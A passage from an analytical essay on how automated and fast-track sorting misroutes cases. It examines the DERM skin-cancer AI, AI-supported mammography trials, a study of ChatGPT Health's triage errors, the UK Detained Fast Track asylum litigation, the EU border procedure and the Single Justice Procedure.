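According to NICE, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma in the company's data from NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023. Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 600 have cancer. At 97% sensitivity, it labels 18 of the cancers as benign. If it discharges 3,000 people, the missed share is 3% (18 of 600 cancers) and the lane error rate is 0.6% (18 of 3,000 discharges).

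The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747, about a third, could be used to calculate sensitivity. To be included, a lesion had to come from a hospital service, have been assessed by a recent version of DERM, and have a known final outcome. Leaving out results from old software is sensible, but requiring a known outcome risks verification bias, because a cancer that DERM and everyone else took for a harmless mole may never be biopsied, and so may never be counted as a miss.

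Two studies compared DERM directly with dermatologists. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers each method flagged, and specificity is the share of non-cancers it cleared.

| Study | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003, against face-to-face assessment | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005, against assessment of photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

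NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. This does not establish that DERM misses no more, because neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. The second study was also too small to reveal much about melanoma, the most dangerous of the cancers. One of its co-authors pointed out to NICE that DERM and the dermatologists each missed one of seven melanomas. DERM-003 treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as correct for every lesion that was not biopsied.

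NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read by a clinician would raise that to about 98%. Among the 600 cancers in the example, that would cut the number missed from 30 to 12. If DERM had proposed 3,000 discharges, clinicians would find one extra cancer for about every 170 files they reviewed. Whether this is worth a dermatologist's time depends on what else they would be doing.

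### Why second readers overturned so many discharges

In a 2023 study of two NHS trusts by Thomas and colleagues, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Few of the people DERM proposed to discharge could have had cancer, since its sensitivity for cancer there was between 96% and 100%.

In the example of 10,000 patients, if DERM missed 4% of the 600 cancers, the worst figure in that range, 24 of its 3,000 proposed discharges would be people with cancer. Second readers who overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges would keep 1,200 to 1,500 people in the system. Even if they caught all 24, about 98% of the patients they kept would not have cancer.

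A clinician can have good reasons to keep such a patient. The photograph may not be clear enough to rule cancer out, or the patient may have another condition that needs treatment. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer, so it can't diagnose most of the other conditions that bring people to a dermatologist. Clinicians may also be more cautious than the software when they have only a photograph. Some of the overturned discharges may therefore have been routing errors but not missed cancers, because the patient did need a full examination, though the rate of disagreement doesn't show how many.

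The reversals show that the second readers were not rubber-stamping DERM's answers, as Home Office officers may have done with green visa applications. They also show how much of the time saving depends on removing those readers, since a hospital saves little work if clinicians review every proposed discharge and reverse nearly half. NHS England made this argument to NICE, saying that only automated use can really reduce the burden of initial assessments. But a hospital that drops the second read also stops learning which discharges a clinician would have reversed.

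### Black and brown skin

DERM's developers have tested it mainly on white people. None of the people in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did. Less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in Britain are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so even a large study will include few of their cancers.

The company's recent data showed no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered there to be too little data to be sure. For example, if a study included 20 such cancers and the software caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The committee recommended that a healthcare professional review DERM's result for every patient with black or brown skin, and NHS England wants this to continue throughout the three years.

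This is a sensible routing rule. It sends these patients to a person because nobody yet knows whether DERM is worse for them, and the reviews produce the missing evidence. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company's platform can automatically refer any patient with one of the two darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. This affects about 2% to 4% of patients. The company also notes that NICE's guidance is only guidance, which hospitals can consider locally.

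The rule depends on staff rating the patient's skin tone correctly. They usually use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types, but the clinical experts who advised NICE wanted studies to measure skin tone with a light-based instrument, which is more accurate. If staff rate a patient's skin one step too light, the patient could miss the human review.

DERM can't assess some lesions, so they go to a dermatologist whatever the patient's skin tone. These include lesions on the palms or soles, which are more common in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups and carry a higher risk of cancer. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM because of their position, hair or some other feature.

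### Monitoring results up to late 2025

The largest set of results comes from the company. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and four other Skin Analytics employees, covers lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. The researchers had confirmed outcomes for 90,236 of 116,419 lesions (77.5%), a much higher proportion than in the data that NICE considered.

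Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports that DERM flagged 98% of 9,742 skin cancers and 97% of 1,889 melanomas. DERM did not flag roughly 200 of the skin cancers.

The company also emphasises *negative predictive value*, the share of lesions cleared by DERM that were free of cancer. This was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. It is 100% minus the lane error rate, and it looks just as good when most lesions are harmless. Only about 2% of the lesions with known outcomes were melanomas, so a program that cleared lesions at random would have scored about 98% for melanoma. DERM did far better than chance, but its 97% sensitivity is more useful to someone who has a melanoma.

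McLauchlan and colleagues included only lesions that a dermatologist had also reviewed, to avoid verification bias. This removes much of the bias, because a dermatologist had a chance to catch the cancers that DERM cleared. But it also seems to exclude the patients of most interest here, those whom DERM discharged with nobody checking. DERM's sensitivity may well be similar for them, since the program is the same. However, unlike the roughly 200 patients with missed cancers, patients at an autonomous site have no dermatologist to notice a mistake.

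Some bias also remains. When DERM and the dermatologist both considered a lesion benign, the lesion usually wasn't biopsied, and the dermatologist's opinion was treated as the correct answer. A cancer that both missed would count as a success for DERM unless it was found later.

DERM also correctly identified 87.1% of the benign lesions that dermatologists diagnosed by eye, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that needed a biopsy. This is roughly what one would want from a sorting rule, since DERM referred most of the lesions that doctors found difficult.

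### Missed cancers at two trusts

Two clinicians who use DERM told NICE about the cancers it had missed at their trusts. At a trust in rural East Anglia that had entered almost 9,000 cases since October 2021, DERM had missed four: a lentigo maligna (a type of early melanoma), two squamous cell carcinomas and a basal cell carcinoma. In September 2024 the trust's dermatologists stopped second-reading benign results. They continued to monitor the service, but a missed cancer there will now be found only if the patient notices a change, returns to a GP and gets another referral.

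At the other trust, DERM had missed six cancers among more than 12,000 patients since April 2022, including two thin invasive melanomas. The clinician there compared this with 18 missed or delayed cancers that colleagues had noticed in eight months among patients whom DERM had not assessed. The clinician called the comparison anecdotal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients were in the second group. But the clinician's broader complaint is fair, because hospitals rarely measure how many skin cancers dermatologists miss, and people may therefore be comparing DERM with an imaginary doctor who misses none.

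These counts include only the missed cancers that somebody found. If about 720 of the 12,000 patients had cancer, in line with the national 6%, a sensitivity of 97% would mean about 22 missed cancers, not six. DERM may have done better at this trust than elsewhere, or second readers may have caught cancers that the clinician didn't count as misses. Some missed cancers may also still be undiscovered.

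### Dermatologists' objections

The British Association of Dermatologists told NICE that the assessment risked proposing a model of care without thoroughly evaluating its effects on the whole patient pathway. A patient with severe eczema does not have cancer but may still need a dermatologist, so when DERM removes them from the urgent queue, they join the routine one. If this happens to many patients, DERM moves work between queues and frees less time than one would estimate from the discharge figures. NICE's clinical experts shared this concern.

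Other clinicians complained about false alarms. One said that DERM tended to mistake ulcerated basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, for melanomas. The same clinician found it hard to tell patients they needed no treatment after the software had rated them high risk, and suspected that biopsies had gone up as a result. A machine's rating can thus influence the care of patients who do see a clinician, much as a triage nurse's rating can.

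Supporters of DERM reply that the existing system misroutes many people. Skin Analytics told NICE that about one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are in patients on non-urgent pathways, where some wait up to 12 months. GPs therefore send far more of these cancers to non-urgent pathways than DERM would discharge. If autonomous discharge shortens the non-urgent wait, it could prevent more harm than it causes. So the disagreement is largely about whether autonomous discharge frees dermatologists' time, and NICE asked for more evidence on this. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* asks hospitals to record appointments, biopsies, referrals to non-urgent pathways and time to diagnosis.

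Lay members of NICE's committee worried that patients discharged by software might not believe the result and would go back to their GP. Those visits would cost the NHS money, but they are also the only way for a patient whose cancer DERM has missed to get the mistake corrected.

### Mammograms and interval cancers

Breast screening offers a better way to count missed cases. Doctors diagnose some cancers after a normal result but before the next scheduled screening. These are called *interval cancers*. A growing tumour tends to cause symptoms whether software or a radiologist cleared the mammogram, so interval cancers can reveal mistakes in cases that nobody checked again.

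The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI-supported mammography screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so even the low-scoring cases were not fully automated.

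Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading and followed them for two years. *AI support in breast cancer screening* (Lund University) and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) give the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading by two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
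| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers. The university reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI support, which is encouraging, though Sánchez treats these comparisons as descriptive.

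The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't show how many women benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it just as much as finding a deadly one. With AI support, radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped, but some might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

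An interval cancer is also not always a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). The other 82 had no visible abnormality, either because the cancer was not yet there or because it did not show up. Interval cancers are therefore most useful for comparing two ways of screening similar women, as MASAI did, because both groups will have about the same number of cancers that no one could have seen.

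### What would happen if nobody read the low scores

MASAI can't show whether it would be safe to leave low-score mammograms unread. A Norwegian study comes closer to answering this, although it used past mammograms and didn't affect anyone's care. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to examinations from 2004 to 2021, each already read by two radiologists. The researchers then checked which cancers were among the 70% of examinations that the system rated least suspicious.

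| | All examinations | In the least suspicious 70% | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5,977 | 107 | 1.8% |
| Interval cancers | 1,812 | 625 | 34.5% |
| Both | 7,789 | 732 | 9.4% |

If a screening programme counted only the cancers its radiologists had found, it would conclude that the automated lane missed 1.8% of cancers. Including interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, would raise that figure to 9.4%. Even then, the lane's error rate would be about 0.1%, because the lane would hold more than 700,000 examinations.

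But two radiologists had also passed the 625 women with interval cancers as healthy, so automation would not have made those women worse off. The 107 cancers are the better estimate of the harm automation would have done. The software might also help to find cancers. The 3% of examinations that it rated most suspicious included 344 interval cancers, again in women whom radiologists had cleared. If radiologists had looked harder at those mammograms and recognised even a third of the cancers, that would have more than made up for the 107. They might not have managed this, since cytoscreeners in the MAVARIC trial often failed to recognise abnormalities that the software had shown them.

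Interval cancers can also expose a weakness in software updates. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, another Norwegian study, compared two versions of an AI system of the kind used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45% with both versions. A programme that judged the update only by cancers found at screening would have seen a clear improvement, even though the software was no better at spotting the cancers that radiologists missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader.

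Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, have tested partly automated breast screening on current patients in a trial of 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, radiologists did not read mammograms that the software rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the workload fell by 63.6% and that the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The share of women called back for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Detection increased with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that builds a three-dimensional image.

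According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, each examination went through both the AI strategy and standard reading by two radiologists. The design resembles MAVARIC's and can reveal a cancer that the software missed and radiologists caught, but a cancer that both missed will appear only as an interval cancer. The Córdoba results are good evidence that software can pick out a large group of mammograms with few detectable cancers. They can't yet show what happens after a programme drops the standard reading, when radiologists know that the software flagged every mammogram they see as suspicious.

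### Advice from ChatGPT Health

DERM and the mammography systems work inside health services that can call a patient back. ChatGPT Health gives advice directly to the public, and no clinician sees the conversation unless the user decides to consult one. OpenAI reported within weeks of the launch that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information and guidance.

The February 2026 test of the tool by Ramaswamy and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*, used 60 written scenarios from 21 medical specialties. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, describes the method. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team then collected 960 responses by presenting each scenario in 16 versions, which varied details such as whether someone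 played down the symptoms and whether the patient had insurance or transport.

According to the press release, the tool undertriaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. This is the 52% described earlier, which covers only the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios. Including the four textbook emergencies lowers the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, so the result depends heavily on which conditions the researchers count. More importantly, the tool's errors were concentrated in emergencies that don't look like emergencies at first, which is when people are most likely to need advice.

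The tool handled suicide risk worse in one respect. It was supposed to direct people in danger to a crisis line, but the researchers found that this alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves. A sorting rule that gives the least help to those who most need it can do more damage than a random one.

Using written scenarios instead of real conversations could make the results look better or worse. A clinician's description is clear and complete, and it may include test results that a person at home wouldn't have, such as the raised carbon dioxide level in the asthma case. Real users leave things out, but they can also answer follow-up questions, ignore the advice or ask someone else. If they follow bad advice and get worse, the hospital may never learn what the tool told them, and OpenAI may never learn that they went to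 hospital.

The test also covers the tool only as it was in early 2026. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the researchers plan to test updated versions. A later experiment, on a quite different task, gives a reason not to assume that general progress has fixed this kind of problem. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 photographs of 200 skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Asked to choose among six diagnoses, the two models got 84 and 85 right. A small image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had retrained for about twenty minutes on public skin images, got 125 right.

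These were difficult lesions, since a doctor had found every one worrying enough to biopsy. Naming the diagnosis is also harder than deciding where to send the patient. A model that mistakes one skin cancer for another still sends the patient to a doctor. But some of the errors would have mattered. Both of the newer models identified an invasive melanoma on a patient's ear as a harmless warty growth and classed the patient as suitable for discharge.

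## Fast-track justice: whether a wrongly sorted case can get out

A patient whom DERM has wrongly discharged can get back to a dermatologist only through a GP. Courts and tribunals usually offer more ways back. A case may leave the fast lane because the person objects, a doctor raises a concern, or a judge thinks the lane unsuitable. Each of these is an *exit route*, a way for a wrongly sorted case to leave the fast or automated lane. Rough sorting at the start does less harm if the exit routes work. Two British procedures provide unusually detailed evidence on whether they do, because judges examined both after things had gone wrong. People make the decisions in both procedures, so the lanes are fast but not automated.

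### Detained for a quick decision

From the early 2000s until 2015, the Home Office used a system called the Detained Fast Track to detain some asylum seekers while it decided their claims, even if it had no reason to think they would run away. In 2012 it put 2,482 people on the track, about 9% of asylum applicants. Officials normally interviewed them and decided within two weeks, and by 2013 they expected to finish the whole process, including any appeal, in 28 days.

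Ouseley (2014) examined the fast track in *Detention Action v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a High Court case brought by the charity Detention Action. Officials could put an applicant on the track if it appeared from the known facts that "a quick decision is possible" and no exclusion applied. The exclusions covered families, children whose age nobody disputed, women at least 24 weeks pregnant, and people whose illness or disability a detention centre couldn't manage. They also covered people with independent evidence of torture and people whom a specialist authority had already accepted as possible victims of trafficking.

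Officials also had an unpublished list that marked countries red, amber or green. It mainly recorded how easily the Home Office could get travel documents to remove people whose claims had failed, along with practical matters such as the supply of interpreters. If the country was green, officials could usually choose the fast track without consulting anyone senior. Ouseley thought it would be absurd to ignore whether the Home Office could remove a failed applicant. He accepted that the list was a working aid and not a secret policy, though he saw no good reason to keep it from applicants. But the list meant that a case was "easy" partly because the applicant would be easy to deport, which has no bearing on whether that person needs protection.

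The track began with a pilot at Harmondsworth, a detention centre near Heathrow, that took only single men from countries the Home Office considered generally safe. In the pilot, 19 of 995 first appeals (1.9%) succeeded. By 2013 the track had no nationality requirement, and officials were putting people on it whom they had once routinely left out, such as women from Pakistan. About 7% of appeals then succeeded. One would expect that rise if harder cases were getting in, although the countries involved and the supply of lawyers had also changed. In Legal Action Group's *Speed kills*, lawyers argue that changes like these undermined the premises on which courts had earlier found the track lawful.

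### What applicants left out at screening

An officer, usually in uniform, held a short screening interview with each applicant. The officer asked standard questions about identity, travel, family, health and documents, and then asked whom the applicant feared and why. Most applicants had no lawyer with them. A small Home Office unit read the answers alongside other records and chose a track for each case.

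Officers did not ask whether the applicant had been tortured. The Home Office reasoned that applicants who didn't yet trust the interviewer might say no, and that this answer could count against them later. A charity that treated torture survivors thought early disclosure was worth the risk. Ouseley declined to choose between the two approaches, as another judge had in 2008.

Few applicants volunteered the information. Telling the officer would not have been enough anyway, because the exclusion required independent evidence, and hardly anyone brings a medical report to a first interview. The Home Office required this evidence so that a bare allegation would not become a simple way to avoid detention, and Ouseley accepted the requirement as lawful.

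Trafficking was at least as hard to detect. People under a trafficker's control often first meet an official when police or immigration officers arrest them. Such arrests led to over 70% of entries to the track between April and October 2013. Trafficked people may fear reprisals against their families if they talk. The exclusion applied only once the specialist authority had found reasonable grounds to suspect trafficking. The authority aimed to decide within five working days of a referral, so applicants almost never had a decision in time for screening. The Chief Inspector of Prisons reported in 2013 that officials had not referred even some women they found in a brothel.

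The rule excluded people from the fast track on the basis of facts that they were unlikely to reveal, or couldn't yet prove, when officials applied it. Officials sometimes made mistakes even when they had the relevant facts. They fast-tracked a Jamaican man who said he would be persecuted in Jamaica for being gay, even though he had told them that supporting evidence existed. In 2013 the Court of Appeal thought it obvious that he could not get the evidence in time for a fair decision. The Home Office then added a question about further documents to the interview. Ouseley wanted officers to go further by explaining the timetable and asking applicants directly whether there was any reason their claim didn't suit it.

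### Leaving the track

Doctors at the detention centres provided one way out. Under Rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules, they had to report any concern that a detainee might have been tortured, and the Home Office was meant to respond within two working days. The detainee didn't have to apply. In a Home Office audit, only 9% of Rule 35 reports led to release. The audit covered all immigration detainees and all types of report, so the figure for torture reports from the fast track may have been different. Ouseley concluded from the evidence as a whole that these reports were not the safeguard they were supposed to be. Inspectors had criticised the quality of both the reports and the replies, and officials had rejected some reports because the alleged torturers did not work for a state, although the policy no longer required that.

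The medical examination could even harm a detainee's case. A solicitor described three people who had denied being tortured when medical staff asked them on arrival. Their asylum interviewers later used the denials to cast doubt on their accounts.

Two charities, the Helen Bamber Foundation and Freedom from Torture, provided a more effective way out. The Home Office released anyone who got an appointment with either charity before a decision on their claim. Between April and September 2013, it released 21.5% of the people on the track, including about 10% before a first decision. Slightly more than half of that 10% were released because of an appointment. About 2,300 people entered the track in those months, so appointments led to the release of more than 110 people. Over the same period, Rule 35 reports led to the release of four people, apparently across all immigration detention.

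The difference probably arose because officials had nothing to judge when an applicant had an appointment, but had to decide whether a doctor's report counted as independent evidence. Applicants needed a lawyer to get the appointment, though, and the lawyer often had less than 24 hours between first hearing about the torture and the Home Office's decision. A solicitor at Duncan Lewis, a firm that represented about 1,200 people a year on the track, knew of only one client in eight years who had left it on torture grounds without a referral to one of the charities. The charities were struggling to keep up.

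The early releases also led to a dispute about the screening. John Vine, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, told a parliamentary committee that about a third of the people in a sample had left the track very quickly. The committee took this to mean that officials had wrongly allocated a third of cases. Ouseley rejected that reading with good reason, because some of those people had left after producing information that the screening officer could not have known, which is what exit routes are for. Likewise, the 78.5% whom the Home Office did not release did not necessarily belong on the track.

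### Refusals that seem to prove the sorting right

The Home Office refused 99% of claims on the fast track and 74% of those outside it. Judges upheld 93% of the fast-track refusals that applicants appealed. The Home Secretary argued that these figures showed officials were choosing weak claims and deciding them correctly, while Detention Action argued that they showed how badly the track hampered applicants.

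Neither side could prove its point from these numbers. Suppose the Home Office refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants, all 990 appeal, and 7% of the appeals, about 69, succeed. With the 10 applicants accepted at the start, 79 people get protection. If only those 79 needed it, no mistakes remained after the appeals. But if 200 people needed it, 121 of them went without, perhaps because their medical reports or witnesses did not arrive in time. In both cases, the Home Office would report refusing 99% of applicants and winning 93% of appeals.

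An appeal is a good check on a first decision if the judge has better evidence than the official had. On the fast track, the applicant had only about seven working days to find such evidence, while still in detention. The Court of Appeal had also observed in an earlier case that an applicant interviewed under unacceptable stress may leave things out or contradict a later account, and that an appeal may not be able to repair the damage. Similarly, when a low triage rating leads to fewer tests for an emergency patient, the lack of tests makes the rating look correct.

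Applicants who gave up also made the track look accurate, because a withdrawn claim leaves no decision that anyone could later find wrong. In 2013, 54% of those who entered the track left Britain under a scheme that helped people return voluntarily. The head of Refugee Action, a charity involved in the scheme, feared that some of them had dropped good claims to get out of detention. Ouseley did not think the evidence established this, and he accepted the Home Office's use of the figures to show that the track was useful.

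Some evidence casts doubt on whether better access to lawyers would have changed the results. In late 2012, 64% of appellants at Yarl's Wood, the women's detention centre, had a lawyer for their appeal, and 2% of appeals there succeeded. At Harmondsworth, only 48% had a lawyer, yet 9% of appeals succeeded. This comparison is weak because the two centres held different people, but it is a reason not to assume that most of the refusals were mistakes. The Home Office could have learned more by randomly choosing some applicants who met the fast-track test, sending them through the ordinary process, and comparing the results.

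The fast track helped the Home Office remove people. From 2008 to 2012, the Home Office removed between 50% and 71% of fast-track entrants at the end of the process, compared with 17% to 30% of other applicants. This counts as success if the refusals were right, but removing people made any wrong refusals harder to correct.

### Late lawyers and short deadlines

Ouseley found most of the system lawful, including the test for entry, the country list and the use of detention during appeals. He also found the screening interview lawful, though he thought officers should have asked better questions. He objected that applicants met a lawyer too late.

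People waited in detention for more than a week on average before their main interview, and for much of that time the Home Office did no work on their case. For most people who wanted a publicly funded lawyer, it assigned one only a day or two before the interview. Many first met their lawyer on the day of the interview, sometimes for only half an hour. Ouseley held that this created an unacceptably high risk of unfairness for applicants who might be vulnerable.

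He reached this conclusion by considering the safeguards together. Screening was bound to miss some torture and trafficking cases, and Rule 35 wasn't catching them later, so a lawyer with time to win the client's trust had become the main protection. He added that the Home Office might not need to provide lawyers earlier if it improved the screening, made Rule 35 effective or allowed more time, since a stronger safeguard at one stage could make up for a weaker one at another.

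A year later, in *Detention Action v First-tier Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber)*, the High Court compared the separate rules for fast-track appeals with the ordinary ones (Nicol, 2015).

| Step | Ordinary appeal | Fast-track appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant lodges the appeal | Within 14 days | Within 2 working days |
| Home Office supplies its evidence | Within 28 days | Within 2 working days |
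| Hearing | No set time | Within 3 working days of that evidence, if possible |
| Tribunal gives its decision | No set time | Within 2 working days of the hearing |
| Applicant seeks permission for a further appeal | Within 14 days | Within 3 working days |
| Judge postpones the hearing | General power to do so | Only to a date within 10 working days |

In the seven working days before the hearing, a lawyer might need to take a statement from the client, have documents translated, find an expert witness and apply for bail. A judge could transfer a case to the ordinary process if the tribunal could not decide it justly in the time allowed. But in practice the applicant's first chance to argue for a transfer in person was at the hearing, so the lawyer also had to prepare the full appeal in case the judge refused.

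Nicol held that the short deadlines, combined with how applicants were made subject to them, were structurally unfair. The Home Secretary was the applicant's opponent in the appeal, yet her decision to detain someone at one of three centres also put that person on the fast timetable. Applicants who thought they had a strong case and wanted a quick hearing could not ask for one.

The committee that wrote these rules had itself been misled by the kind of figures the Home Secretary relied on. In 2013 it had proposed having no separate fast track because it knew of concerns that appellants could not prepare properly, but it later changed its mind. As far as Nicol could tell from the minutes, this was because most hearings went ahead without a postponement, and at least one member thought this showed that the judges' oversight was working. Nicol replied that it might instead show how hard it was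 to prepare a successful application in seven working days. Ouseley had made the same point about transfers under the earlier version of the rules, when judges moved only 6% of appeals off the track.

The Court of Appeal upheld Nicol's decision in July 2015. According to a summary in the European Database of Asylum Law, Lord Dyson saw a further problem with asking for a transfer. The applicant had to tell the judge that there was too little evidence for a fair hearing. If the judge refused the transfer, the applicant then had to argue that the same evidence was enough to prove the claim. A failed request could therefore weaken the applicant's case.

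Ministers had already suspended the track on 2 July, as Detention Action's *Further defeat for government over Fast Track asylum process* (2015) records. The Home Office replaced it with a new process for deciding claims in detention. A High Court judge broadly dismissed a challenge to the replacement, according to a later Court of Appeal judgment.

### Old appeals under unfair rules

The court rulings came too late for people who had already lost a fast-track appeal. At first, the tribunal's president gave them a standard letter to apply for a new hearing. But most fast-track appeals were heard under earlier rules, in force from 2005 to 2014, and the High Court later held that the tribunal had no power to set those decisions aside. Anyone who wanted to challenge one had to seek judicial review, a separate court action (Temple Garden Chambers, *Supreme Court decision on fast track asylum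 appeals*, 2021). The barristers' chambers 1 Crown Office Row (2021) put the number of appeals heard under the earlier rules at 10,000.

A Vietnamese woman known as TN tried to have all of them declared void. The Home Office had put her on the track on 2 August 2014, interviewed her on 12 August and refused her claim on 14 August. The tribunal dismissed her appeal on 22 August because it did not believe her account. About a year later, two days before her planned removal, she said for the first time that she was a victim of trafficking.

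In *R (on the application of TN (Vietnam)) v Secretary of State* (2021), the UK Supreme Court accepted that the system had been unfair but unanimously dismissed TN's case. It held that an unfair system does not make every hearing unfair, and that a court must find unfairness in the particular case before setting the decision aside. It let stand the lower court's finding that TN's own hearing had been fair. Her trafficking claim, made in 2015, was still undecided.

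The ruling is defensible in law, since many of the 10,000 claims would probably have failed under any rules. But it leaves correcting the errors to the people the track had served worst, and the Home Office had since removed many of them from the UK. They would have to learn about the ruling, find a lawyer, possibly from abroad, and prove what had gone wrong at a hearing years earlier.

### Sorting by nationality at the EU's borders

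Since June 2026, the European Union has applied a new border procedure to asylum claims under its 2024 Asylum Procedure Regulation. Member states must use it for certain people who arrive without permission to enter. These include people who have misled the authorities or pose a security risk, and nationals of countries whose applicants receive protection in 20% or fewer of first decisions in the EU. States normally have to finish the procedure, including a first appeal, within 12 weeks. That is three times as long as the British track allowed, but applicants who lose may still have only five to ten days to appeal.

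The 20% threshold is a clearer routing rule than whether "a quick decision is possible", and anybody can look up the figures. But a national average is a poor guide to one person's claim. A gay man or a journalist may need protection from a country whose other nationals rarely do. The regulation lets officials exempt people whose group the average doesn't represent, or whose country has changed greatly since the figures came out. Officials need to know the relevant facts early to apply either exemption, but people often hold these facts back, as the British screening interviews show.

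The rule could also produce the low recorded rates that trigger it. Suppose conditions in a country get worse, and full examinations would now find that 24% of its nationals need protection. If fast procedures miss one in five of those people, the recorded rate will be about 19%, and next year's applicants will be sent through fast procedures too. The regulation's drafters allowed for part of this problem by telling officials to consider large differences between first decisions and final ones. That helps if appeals correct the mistakes, but not if they suffer from the same shortage of time and evidence.

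Officials must take a case out of the border procedure, even if the applicant hasn't objected, when the grounds for using it no longer apply or when they can't give a vulnerable applicant the necessary support there. The British Home Office also had to keep checking that cases were suitable for its fast track, but lawyers said it rarely removed one at the appeal stage. The border procedure is too new for anyone to know whether European officials will do better.

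### Convictions on paper

The Single Justice Procedure, which Parliament created in 2015, handles minor criminal cases in England and Wales, such as driving without insurance or watching television without a licence. It covers only adults and companies, and only offences that can't lead to prison. A prosecutor, which may be a public body or a train company, posts the defendant a charge and the evidence. Defendants can plead guilty, but if they plead not guilty or ask for an ordinary hearing, the case leaves the procedure. One magistrate, with a legal adviser available, decides all the other cases by reading the papers in private. Ordinarily, at least two magistrates would hear a trial.

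If the defendant doesn't reply, the case stays on the fast track. The magistrate still has to find the offence proved, but sees only the prosecutor's side. A person might not answer because they are guilty and don't care, because the letter went to an old address, or because they are too ill to deal with their post. The magistrate can't tell from the file which reason applies. People who find out later that they were convicted can make a formal declaration that they didn't know about the case, normally within 21 days of finding out. The case then starts again.

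Many people who plead guilty add a letter of mitigation, explaining, for example, that they were in hospital when their insurance ran out. These letters go to the court, and the prosecutor doesn't normally read them because it has already sent in its evidence and nobody attends on its behalf. Prosecutors are supposed to drop cases that aren't in the public interest, and some would do so if they learned that the defendant had dementia. Magistrates do read the letters, but they can't drop the prosecution. They can impose little or no punishment, or send the case to an open hearing. Since 2023 the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper, has reported a series of convictions of seriously ill and elderly people whose letters the prosecutors had not seen.

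There is a good argument for some procedure of this kind. Before 2015, magistrates dealt with the same offences in open court, but few defendants attended, so magistrates spent whole sessions convicting people who weren't there. Paper trials cost less and free courtrooms for serious crimes. People who admit the offence also don't have to take a day off work. Anyone can have a hearing by asking for one in time. The procedure deals with hundreds of thousands of cases a year, and most of the defendants may well be guilty.

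### 74,000 cases under the wrong Act

Train companies gained access to the procedure in 2016, when a government order listed the offences they could prosecute through it, mainly breaches of railway byelaws. The list left out section 5 of the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which makes it an offence to travel without producing a ticket when asked. Several companies used the procedure for that offence anyway, mostly from 2020 onwards, according to BBC News' *Thousands of train fare prosecutions to be quashed*.

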